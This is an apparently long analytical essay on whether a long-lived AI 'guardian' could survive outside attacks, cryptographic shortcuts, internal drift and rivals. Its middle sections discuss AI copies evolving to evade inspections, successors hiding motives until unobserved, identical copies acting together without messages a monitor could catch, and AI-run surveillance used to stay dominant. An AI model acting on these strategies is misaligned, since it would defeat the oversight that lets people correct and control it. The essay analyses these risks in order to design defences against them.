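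In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in under three days. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key would take more than 10¹⁹ years. An attacker who can try K keys has a chance of success of

$$p = \frac{K}{2^n} \approx K e^{-0.69n}$$

This has the same form as Nagaraj and Lee's formula for prevention, with key length in place of the stock of prevention. If attackers' computers double in speed every two years, adding one bit to the key every two years keeps the risk constant. Adding two bits halves the risk every two years, which is fast enough to keep the total risk finite. At that rate, the key would be a million bits longer after a million years, about the size of a small digital photograph. This contest is strongly defence-dominant, meaning that holding something takes far fewer resources than taking it.

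Quantum computers would do little to change this. The best possible quantum search takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of possible keys, so doubling the key length restores the original security.

### When there is a shortcut

The argument for longer keys assumes that no method of breaking the cipher is much faster than trying every key. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in everyday use. The main evidence is that experts have looked for faster methods and found none, which is weak evidence about kinds of attack that none of them has considered.

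SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It let two parties agree on a secret key over an open network, and was based on SIDH, a scheme from 2011. SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the US standards institute's selection process on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*). By the end of that month, Castryck and Decru had published a program that recovered its secret keys.

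The table compares the work needed for the best earlier general attack with the new program's running times, as given in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022).

| Version of SIKE | Earlier attack, approximate steps | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 2¹⁰⁸ | Under an hour |
| SIKEp503 | 2¹²⁶ | About 2 hours |
| SIKEp610 | 2¹⁵² | About 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | 2¹⁸⁸ | About 20 hours |

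Going from the smallest version to the largest should have multiplied the attacker's work by about 2⁷⁹, but it added less than a day to the new attack.

In SIKE, each party's secret is a long path from one elliptic curve to another. Each publishes the curve at the end of the path, along with some extra points that the other party needs. Castryck and Decru found that these points let an attacker test a guess about the first part of the path, because a correct guess leads to a rare kind of surface that a wrong guess almost never produces. After finding the correct guess, the attacker can move on to the next part. The secret in the smallest version has 137 base-three digits, or about 10⁶⁵ possible values, but an attacker can find it with roughly 300 tests.

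Sutherland said mathematicians had always worried about the extra points in SIDH. The theorem behind the test dated from 1997, long before the scheme. David Jao, one of the inventors of SIDH, accepted the result at once. He warned that "attacks always get better, never worse" when discussing a possible repair in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022).

SIKE was only a candidate, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They said that each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but years of apparently safe use had not revealed them. They aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies are withholding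 their methods and plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

The new standards may not last forever either. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum attack on related lattice problems, separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement. A group of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack is impractical today, since it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to break even the smallest versions of the standards. But it means security against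 quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed if designers made the lattices larger in a certain way.

If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work by 2¹⁰²⁴. If a better attack takes n raised to the power log₂n steps, the same doubling multiplies the work by only about two million. The actual standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size, so the attack's slower growth doesn't apply to them directly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

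Some shortcuts for solving hard problems exist only in theory. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that solving certain logic puzzles takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm is therefore no use to a codebreaker, though it does show that a widely used assumption about the absence of shortcuts can be false.

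### The one-time pad

The one-time pad keeps messages secret without any assumption about shortcuts for breaking it. It uses a random key as long as the message and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. For any scrambled text, every possible message of the same length corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. In a version that uses letters, the same six scrambled letters could decode to ATTACK under one key and DEFEND under another. Shannon proved in the 1940s that even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the scrambled text except the message's length.

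The keys are hard to handle because the two parties need a key as long as all the messages they will ever send, and must keep it secret and never use any part of it twice. Soviet intelligence reused some pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of its traffic. A guardian could probably store enough key. If two of its sites exchanged a megabyte a day, ten terabytes of key would last about 27,000 years, although the guardian would have to keep copying the key to new drives as the old ones wore out.

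Someone could still steal the key or bribe the courier. An attacker who knows what a message says can also change it without the key by flipping the right bits of the encrypted text, so the guardian would need a separate check for tampering. Such checks can also be secure however much computing power the attacker has, but they use up more key.

### What an opponent with foresight could do

Four conditions helped the defenders in these cases, though no case had all four: opponents had to overcome several barriers at once, defence took far fewer resources than attack, defenders acted early, and there was a finite set of opponents to eliminate. Each condition gives less protection against an opponent that can plan.

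**Barriers that must be crossed together.** Unlike a pathogen, an opponent that plans can hold back a way through one barrier until it has found ways through the others. Suppose a guardian has three barriers, and an opponent has a separate 1% chance each year of finding a way through each. If the guardian replaces all three every year, the opponent must find all three ways through in the same year, which takes a million years on average. If the guardian replaces them every ten years, the average falls to about 11,000 years, and if it never replaces them, to about 180. A secret key is a better barrier, because an opponent who gets half of it right normally can't tell. SIKE lost this protection when researchers found a way to test part of the key.

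**Resource advantages for the defender.** A defender's advantage in resources applies only to a particular method of attack. An attacker that lacks the computing power to try every key will look for a shortcut or steal the key. It can also copy encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing this. Switching to a new cipher protects future messages but not the copies. The guardian therefore has to choose the right cipher the first time for any secret it must keep forever, such as a permanent flaw in its own design.

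Defenders can make a shortcut less damaging. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Engineers have to replace schemes as fast as shortcuts are discovered, and the NCSC says in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is now developing more quickly than people are used to.

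Acting early is harder against an adversary that plans, because it can prepare in secret. A guardian could respond with wider surveillance, or with defences that are always ready, like a vaccinated immune system. But those always-ready defences may not detect an attack that the guardian has never seen.

Of the conditions that favour defence, a finite set of opponents helps most, because eliminating them all ends the race. Smallpox had no animal host in which to survive, whereas human opponents or rival AIs could conceal a few survivors, keep copies of themselves or their plans, or recruit others. New opponents could also arise after the old ones had gone. Most countries stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox after eradication, and far fewer people would now be immune if somebody brought the virus back. A guardian that dismantled its defences after its last opponent disappeared would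 be similarly exposed to a new one.

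## Opponents that arise inside the guardian

A guardian that defeated every outside opponent could still face new ones among its many copies and subsystems. A copy or subsystem that turned against it would already have passwords, computing power and knowledge of the defences. Such an opponent can begin as a copying error, which is a random threat, and become an adaptive threat if the error spreads.

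### From copying error to opponent

Natural selection can act on software as well as on living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for this from the biologist Richard Lewontin: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

A guardian might run a billion copies of one system and make new copies from existing ones. One copy could change slightly, because of a flipped bit or something it has learned, and start to request a little more computing time than it needs. If the guardian makes no new copies from it, this is an ordinary fault that ends when the guardian replaces the copy. Otherwise, the new copies inherit the habit. The extra computing time lets them finish more work, so if the guardian prefers to duplicate its most productive copies, it will duplicate these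 more often and the habit will spread, even though no copy intends it to.

Inspections work against this. If the variant has a copying advantage s over ordinary copies in each round, and inspectors remove a share c of its copies each round, it spreads only if

$$(1+s)(1-c) > 1$$

With an advantage of 10% and a removal rate of 10%, the variant's numbers shrink by 1% a round until it dies out. But another small change might make it harder to notice, for example by keeping its requests just below the level that triggers an inspection. If inspectors then catch only 5% a round, its numbers grow by 4.5% a round, and one copy becomes a million in a little over 300 rounds. Inspection has then favoured variants that are hard to notice, much as a drug favours resistant bacteria. A later change might disable the inspections altogether. Since these copies are intelligent, one might eventually work out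 what the inspectors look for and plan around it, which would make it a strategic threat.

Experiments have already produced the early steps. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), language models reproduced themselves with inherited variation, and selection made them better at reproducing. Most of the models were very small, and the only large one tested couldn't pass on its full competence. Selection can also occur when models don't copy themselves. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whole trained models form lineages, because developers copy, adapt and build on the ones that do well in use and abandon the others.

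### How a cancer starts

Cancer is the best-measured example of parts of a system harming the whole. A cell that acquires certain mutations multiplies in a way that harms the body, and its descendants inherit those mutations.

By the early 1950s, researchers had noticed that deaths from cancer rise with roughly the sixth power of age. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, tested an explanation that Nordling had proposed the year before, in which a cell turns cancerous only after about seven successive changes. For k changes that must happen in a fixed order, the rate of new cancers at age t is approximately

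$$I(t) \approx \frac{N\,p_1\,p_2\cdots p_k}{(k-1)!}\;t^{\,k-1}$$

where N is the number of cells and pᵢ is the chance per year that a cell undergoes change number i, once it has undergone the ones before.

When a change is rare, the chance that a cell has undergone it by age t is about p times t. Multiplying these chances for the first k − 1 changes gives the power t^(k−1). The product is divided by (k − 1)! because only one of the possible orders counts. The last change must happen at age t, so it contributes its rate but no further power of age. With seven changes, a person of 70 has 64 times the risk of a person of 35.

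Armitage and Doll compared this with deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 among people aged 25 to 74. For cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas in both sexes, and of the oesophagus in men, the fitted powers of age lay between 4.97 and 6.48. Other cancers, such as lung and breast cancer, fitted badly. They attributed this to causes that vary over a lifetime or between generations, such as hormones and smoking. They warned that the pattern did not prove there are seven stages. Fewer stages would be enough if one of the changes became more frequent with age. Deaths from some other diseases, including coronary thrombosis, also rise in a similar way.

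Their mathematics also shows that a brief rise in the rate of the first change does far more harm in childhood than in middle age, because cells altered in childhood have decades to acquire the other changes. Similarly, a guardian that was careless in its first century and strict afterwards could still be running copies already partway to becoming dangerous.

If a copy needs seven rare changes to become dangerous, the hazard rises with the sixth power of the copy's age. A guardian needs the hazard to fall over time instead. Unlike a body, it can reset its parts to their original state. If each reset removes all the changes, resetting twice as often divides the average hazard by 64.

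This large benefit depends on the changes staying rare and independent. In 1975 Richard Peto and colleagues pointed out in *Cancer and ageing in mice and men* that an early change may damage the cell's DNA repair and so make later changes more likely. The equivalent for a guardian is a first error in the checking or resetting software.

### Peto's paradox

By the same reasoning, large, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. If risk rises in proportion to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, a human's risk should be roughly 700 billion times a mouse's. In a model from *Resolving Peto's paradox*, a 1% lifetime risk in a mouse becomes a certainty in an animal with the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale, unless the animal has evolved better protection. Cancer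 risk in real animals doesn't rise anywhere near this much, a discrepancy biologists call Peto's paradox.

Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, compares elephants with rock hyraxes, their closest living relatives. About 4.5% of each get cancer, although an elephant weighs some 1,300 times as much, and its longer life should raise its risk about another thousandfold. Elephants must therefore be over a million times better at preventing cancer for their size and lifespan. (Lynch prints 13 million because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

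Modest improvements at each stage can give protection on this scale, because they multiply. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites a model in which elephants, with about 100 times the cell mass of humans, would need a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower to compensate. That fits the formula above, since dividing each of six rates by 2.17 divides the risk by 104.

Elephants seem to rely on removing damaged cells. The gene TP53 helps make such cells stop dividing or destroy themselves. Humans have one copy, and *TP53 copy number expansion* (Sulak, Fong and colleagues, 2016) found 20 in African elephants, the ordinary gene and 19 duplicates called retrogenes. The number of duplicates grew as the elephants' ancestors became larger. Elephant cells self-destruct unusually readily when their DNA is damaged, and cells from other species became more sensitive to damage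 when the researchers gave them elephant retrogenes. However, only 14 of the duplicates could still code for even a shortened protein, and few showed much activity. The duplicates seem to serve less as backups for the ordinary gene than as a way of making cells more sensitive to damage.

Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years and weigh over 80 tonnes, appear to use a different method. Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues, in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, found that whale cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to turn cancerous, though they had expected the opposite. The whale cells repaired broken DNA better and mutated less. In other words, whales have a smaller k than humans but also much smaller values of p. The experiments used connective-tissue cells, whereas most human cancers start in the linings of organs. Paniagua and Joyce (2026),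 in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, note that better DNA repair has also been found in long-lived rodents, bats and rockfish.

A study of 16 mammals, summarised in *From mice to humans*, found that long-lived species acquire far fewer mutations a year, so all the species end their lives with similar totals. If p falls in proportion as lifespan rises, lifespan cancels out of the formula, leaving only the effect of body size.

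In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether the paradox exists. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Earlier studies had mostly found no such link among mammals, but Butler and colleagues argued that their statistical methods were unsuitable, because they used the proportion of animals with cancer instead of modelling the number of cases directly. They also found less cancer than expected in birds and mammals whose body size had evolved quickly. They estimated that this rapid evolution cut the Asian elephant's expected rate of malignant tumours by 56%, to that of an animal a tenth of its size.

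Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had never claimed that size makes no difference. They said the puzzle was that cancer risk doesn't rise by many orders of magnitude with size, which a modest increase doesn't resolve. They also objected that a measure of how fast size changed doesn't distinguish lineages that grew from lineages that shrank. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, likewise thinks that small increases don't refute the paradox. The critics are right on this point, and Butler's own results support their view that large animals have evolved stronger protection.

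The comparison with cancer is encouraging for a guardian because it shows that stronger controls can suppress internal opponents even when the number of parts and the time available grow enormously. Some danger remains, since about 5% of captive elephants still die of cancer. Natural selection does little to lower that rate further once other causes of death matter more, but a guardian could aim for a much lower risk.

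The comparison also makes a guardian's prospects look better than they are, for two reasons. First, Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, calls the paradox circular, because animals could only become large and long-lived if they resisted cancer. Lineages with poor controls stayed small or died out, and a guardian that has to work the first time can't rely on this trial and error. Second, cancers nearly always die with the animal, so each new one starts again from healthy cells, but variants inside a guardian might keep evolving for a million years.

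### Exact copies and frequent resets

Software has an advantage over every animal because it can be copied exactly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction could reduce low-level copying errors to effectively zero. Majority votes work well against small hardware faults because these faults are nearly independent. The hardware needed to keep a calculation's overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In living things, by contrast, evolution can lower mutation rates only to a certain floor, partly because accurate copying has drawbacks. *Self-Replicating Language Models* confirms that language models can set their mutation rate to zero.

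As a further check, a guardian could compare each new copy with a 256-bit fingerprint of the approved version. A randomly damaged copy would match with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if the guardian made a trillion damaged copies every second for a trillion years, the chance that any would pass would be less than one in 10⁴⁵. This is ample protection against accidents, but not against a subsystem that can rewrite the stored fingerprint.

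Error correction preserves what a system started with, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from the system working correctly. A guardian has to learn about a changing world, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this learning might shift its values. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with the rest of a person's thinking. If an AI's values are like that, new experience could alter them. Goals also depend on concepts, which can change. A system told to protect "people" may come to understand the word differently after centuries of contact with uploaded minds, even if every bit of the original instruction is intact.

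One proposed safeguard is to limit how long any system can go on changing and to have less-changed systems check it. Systems that do routine work often return to a tested state. A system that must research one subject for years can't do that, so copies that have spent much less time on the subject must approve each new idea or design. For important decisions, the guardian starts several copies of the original, gives each a different summary of the situation, and lets them compare their conclusions. If an argument regularly makes systems abandon their original values, the guardian can keep it from all its systems.

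Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift in this way. That seems reasonable for drift that differs from copy to copy, because a vote or a comparison will expose it. It is less convincing when the same true information shifts every copy in the same direction. Avoiding such information is also risky, because a guardian that stops investigating new ideas may miss a method of attack or fail to notice that its original values were mistaken.

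Learning can start an evolutionary process if the guardian makes new copies from systems that have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution in AI, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. Copying experienced systems allows the Lamarckian kind, so a shift in values can pass to thousands of descendants. If the guardian instead makes every copy from the approved original, the shift ends at the next reset.

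### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks expects selection to be much harder to stop. Companies and armed forces will compete, and those that adopt the most effective AIs will win. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will usually do better and attract more imitators. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, meaning they spread themselves at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. The effect depends on the number of generations, and AIs could pass through millions of them within a human lifetime.

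This argument still applies if AIs are copied exactly, because variation comes from designers and users as well as from copying errors. It also applies if each AI is trained from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before.

The argument is strongest for an open market and weaker for a guardian that controls all copying. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on, and a guardian without rivals would be an extreme case of such coordination. The guardian could choose which systems to copy on some basis other than their success.

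Still, a guardian could recreate the competition internally. In 2010, one US government agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. Hendrycks uses the example to show how a goal can break up when different departments pursue parts of it. Departments also try to preserve themselves and make the rest of the organisation depend on them. If a guardian gave more computing power to whichever division reported the best results, it would select for good reports, and divisions that exaggerated would grow.

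Copies of a guardian built in different ways are less likely to share a vulnerability, but their differences also allow selection to favor some copies over others, which makes internal opponents harder to avoid. A guardian could get the protection without most of the danger by fixing each design, resetting all the copies regularly, and giving each a share of resources that doesn't depend on its performance. It would then adapt more slowly, which matters if outside opponents are still improving.

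### Successors and hidden motives

Resetting copies to an approved original works until the guardian needs to upgrade that original. Finnveden and colleagues suggest upgrading in small steps, with each new system only slightly more capable than the individual systems that test it, and many testers with more processing power checking each of its decisions. A mistake in an upgrade is worse than drift in a single copy, because the new version becomes the standard for every later reset. If the guardian replaced its design once a century, and each replacement had a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a dangerous change, it would have a 37% chance of getting through a million years without one. It could improve these odds by upgrading less often, making each upgrade safer, or stopping once there was little left to improve.

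The calculation treats bad successors as accidents, but a successor or any other subsystem may also conceal its aims until it is safe to act on them. Volkswagen programmed cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, and Hendrycks expects some AIs to behave similarly. Tests can encourage this because inspectors shut down the AIs that misbehave openly, so those that misbehave only when unobserved become more common. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people can restrain themselves when they might be caught.

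More realistic tests would help, but they can't cover everything. For example, a subsystem could behave perfectly until someone shows it the two prime factors of a particular huge number. It can check them quickly by multiplying, but finding them from the number alone can be extremely hard, and testers who can't find them can't create that situation. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system closely whenever it receives an input that no test could have included, and examining its internal workings for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for a high degree of transparency could achieve it.

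Voting among copies gives little protection against a motive they all share. Methods for reaching agreement when some machines lie require the liars to be a minority, but a motive in the original program will be in every copy. The copies wouldn't need to send messages that a monitor could intercept, because identical systems with the same information will tend to reach the same decision. They could all wait for some public event before acting. Resets don't help either, because they restore the motive along with everything else. Supervision by less experienced copies can catch what a system has picked up since its last reset, but not what it had from the beginning.

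One response is to use supervisors with different goals. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that band together to restrain any member that tries to seize power. This works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks warns that collusion against humans would be catastrophic. A guardian built this way would be less vulnerable to a single hidden motive, but its members' different goals would give them more reasons to fight each other.

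The alternative is to make sure the original is sound before copying it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution without serious competitors could spend far more time on this than a company racing its rivals, and could use inspection methods too slow for commercial use. Exact copying and resets help keep a sound original sound, but if the inspectors miss a hidden motive, the same methods will preserve it for as long as the guardian lasts.

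## Whether a dominant guardian would run out of rivals

Even if the inspectors did their work well and every copy of the guardian wanted to protect humanity, it would still face people who resent its rule, AIs built in secret, and settlers who leave to live elsewhere. But if it held nearly all the world's military and economic power, it might be able to stop any of them from growing strong enough to threaten it, which would end the arms race by leaving only one side in it.

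### How an institution could stay dominant

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that a dominant guardian could run out of rivals. It assumes that nobody can contest an institution's military and economic power, that the institution can produce as many loyal AIs as it wants, and that those AIs will try to keep it in power for as long as they can. The AIs need only be about as capable as people.

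The argument begins with the claim that nobody can harm this institution by going on strike. Human rulers depend on soldiers, tax collectors and engineers who might one day refuse to cooperate, but here loyal AIs command the army, run the power stations and make the spare parts. Administering the whole world would be a huge job, but China already governs close to a fifth of humanity.

Opponents would therefore have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could watch for that. In the extreme case, it would assign one loyal AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about seven times the world's yearly output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would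 reduce the cost to about 7% of output. AI would probably also make the world much richer, reducing the share further.

Watching other AIs is harder because the watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI technology, possibly by banning any system better than its own.

The watchers would sometimes miss things, but a serious plot needs many steps. If a plot has ten risky steps and the watchers have an even chance of noticing each one, about one plot in a thousand goes undetected. The institution can also learn from each mistake it notices. However, the calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and a plotter who has found one blind spot will try to carry out all ten steps there.

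The institution may not need to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues think it fairly likely that the institution would only have to prevent the build-up of great military or destructive power and unauthorised travel to parts of space it doesn't govern, where a colony could grow into a threat. Such travel would probably matter little once the institution had settled all the space within reach. It might also have to suppress a few ideas or inventions, such as designs for superior AIs or arguments that change its own AIs' values.

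They allow two exceptions. One is the hack mentioned earlier, which could do worldwide damage because power is so centralised. The other is an alien civilisation, which could already be stronger than the institution when the two first meet.

### Where the dominance comes from

The argument assumes that an institution is already dominant and explains how it could remain so. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a scenario in which most of the world's major powers agree to set the institution up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a less cooperative route to dominance. If AI speeds up its own improvement, growth will accelerate, and a small lead could soon become decisive.

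For example, suppose each country's capability is inversely proportional to the time left until some date, which is ten years away for the leader and ten and a half for its rival. After five years, the leader is only 10% ahead. Five weeks before the leader's date, it is six times as capable as the rival. But nothing can grow like this for long, and when the leader slows down, the rival will start to catch up. The leader becomes permanently dominant only if it uses the period when it is far ahead to stop the rival.

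Even overwhelming superiority doesn't guarantee victory. KataGo lost to a much weaker player, and with m = 1 a rival outspent a million to one still has one chance in a million. The dominant institution is safer than these examples suggest mainly because it prevents most attacks from starting, so the argument depends heavily on whether its watchers would detect an attack before it began.

A dominant guardian would probably run out of rivals if attacking it took an army, since factories and troops are hard to hide. But one person could prepare a cyberattack in a room, so a sensible opponent would choose that method. This makes the authors' doubt about cybersecurity more serious than a single exception to the rule. The guardian would also never run out of possible opponents while people are born who may dislike it, and at best it could stop any of them from getting far.

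### What the control would cost

An institution that can prevent every revolution can also prevent a justified one. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people could still change the system by voting, if its founders allowed it. MacAskill worries about who the founders would be, because someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic. A dictator would also never have to defend a moral view against anyone who disagreed. If most citizens were AIs, such a ruler might not even need surveillance, because the ruler could design them to approve of the regime.

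A guardian with less power would leave people freer, but it would also have to coexist with rivals. It therefore matters whether a side with only a majority of the resources can keep that majority.

### Copying a rival's best strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, examines this question by supposing that humans control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans should end up with 99% of the influence. They can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, then by symmetry none of the hundred players should do better than the others on average.

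The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent one. The essay takes its title from this assumption. It is plausible for making money, because if the AI has a clever way of trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way for its owners. But some strategies work only for the larger side. For instance, cooperating with people who share your values is more useful when there are more of them.

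Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers failure to align AI the most important. If the best strategy is to build an extremely capable AI, but such AIs always end up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, only someone who wants paperclips can use that strategy.

Several of the other problems arise because humans have more to lose. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't threaten it in return with the same thing, because the AI wouldn't fall ill. It could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. Humans might be easier to win over to a simple ideology than to the complicated values they hold now, which would favour whoever promoted the ideology.

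People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If the AI has 1% of the resources and invests all of them, while humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the total investment is about 9%. Christiano thinks this would probably be a one-off advantage, and that the majority could take some of it back by taxing savers.

Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, argued that an AI that defers to its users is at a disadvantage against a misaligned AI because it will inherit their mistakes, including their inability to follow a subtle plan well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that he meant an AI guided by what its users would want on reflection. That makes the AI more competitive, but Dai still wanted a clearer account of how it would remain under its users' control.

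Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be useful. If the goal is for most of the future to go well, keeping 99% of the influence is nearly as good as keeping all of it. But a guardian needs more, because it has to survive every attack. Copying the AI's strategy keeps the ratio of resources at 99 to 1, so the two sides are in a level arms race and the risk from each attack stays constant. With m = 1, an all-out attack by the AI would have a 1% chance of success, and at one attack a century the guardian would last 10,000 years on average.

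To do better, the guardian would have to use its majority for something other than copying. Christiano makes the same point about large human coalitions, which can stop a minority from doing something bad.

### When there is nothing left to invent

A technological arms race might end by itself if a civilisation reached technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which it has made all the major discoveries it could ever make. MacAskill argues that new technology would then stop upsetting the balance of power, however unpredictable the earlier changes had been. He also argues that change would slow down well before that point as discoveries became scarcer.

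If the guardian and its opponent both have technology at the limits of physics, neither can invent a new kind of weapon or a better defence. The guardian can then increase its lead only by gaining resources or by leaving its rivals with fewer, and the efforts in the contest function depend only on the resources each side can bring to the fight.

At first this looks promising for a guardian that expands into space. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. Against a rival confined to one planet, with m = 1, the chance that an attack succeeds would fall roughly as 1/t³, which is fast enough to keep the total hazard over all time finite.

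However, most of those resources would be too far away to use. A fleet 10,000 light-years from Earth can't help in a battle that lasts a week. The guardian's expansion also has to stop eventually, because the universe is expanding and will carry most galaxies permanently out of reach. After that, the ratio and the hazard stay constant, though the hazard could be very low. If the usable ratio reached a trillion to one, a guardian that faced one attack a century would last 100 trillion years on average.

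Maturity would also make some problems permanent. A guardian may still have undiscovered flaws, because knowing every possible technology isn't the same as having checked every line of a particular program. And if physics allows an attack that can't be defended against, no future invention will stop it. The guardian would also find it hard to tell when it had reached maturity, since a long pause between discoveries looks much like the end of them.

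### Attacking a settled star

The most important factor at maturity is whether attack or defence is easier, because neither side can change it afterwards. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way past them. MacAskill suggests that the defenders' advantage could last indefinitely once people have settled other stars. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, even a weak civilisation could keep the systems it settled first against a much stronger one. Many powers could then coexist without any of them ruling the rest.

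Distance is one reason to expect defenders to have an advantage. To destroy something from another star, an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small target, using a narrow beam or a fast projectile. Suppose the target is a space station four light-years away. The attacker sees where the station was four years ago, and a beam takes another four years to arrive. If the station accelerates throughout those eight years at a millionth of Earth's gravity, in a direction the attacker couldn't predict, the beam could miss by twice the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

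Defenders could also scatter debris around their star systems, so that anything arriving near the speed of light would hit it and break up. But a guardian whose people live on planets has to protect targets that can't move out of the way and whose positions an attacker can calculate centuries ahead.

Defence-dominance also helps a guardian's rivals. If a settled star is nearly impossible to capture, rebels who settle one will be nearly impossible to remove. The guardian must therefore stop unauthorised settlers before they become established, and it may have little time. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A craft carrying an AI and some tiny robots could build an industry on arrival.

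The guardian can't avoid the problem by keeping everyone on Earth forever, because some people will eventually have to leave if humanity is to outlast the planet. *AGI and Lock-in* cites predictions that complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. The planet itself has perhaps seven or eight billion years left.

### Dangers that no one can defend against

Settling other stars protects humanity from disasters that affect one planet. *Space settlement and the time of perils* cites Toby Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that settlement does little against dangers that would reach every planet, such as a misaligned AI or vacuum collapse. The essay questions whether AI belongs on this list because, unlike a vacuum collapse, an AI that spreads as information can take over only a settlement that receives it.

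Our vacuum, the current state of empty space, may be metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but that a state with lower energy exists. *Destroying the universe* compares this to the gas in a fizzy drink. Forming a bubble of the lower-energy state releases energy in proportion to the bubble's volume but takes energy in proportion to its surface area, so small bubbles collapse and bubbles above a critical size grow. A bubble above that size would expand at almost the speed of light, with almost no warning, and the laws of physics inside it would make life and chemistry impossible.

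Such events appear to be extremely rare in nature, so the natural threat is negligible. The concern is that advanced technology could start a bubble. More settlements would then mean more danger, because any one of them could destroy all the others. Ord has calculated that if people settled 100 billion star systems, humanity would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total risk at one in a million per century, each independent settlement would need a risk of no more than one in 10¹⁷ per century.

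Nobody knows whether technology could do this. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 experts, of whom 20 replied. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable, but seven gave 10% or less, six said 50% because they thought the question currently unanswerable, and seven gave 70% or more.

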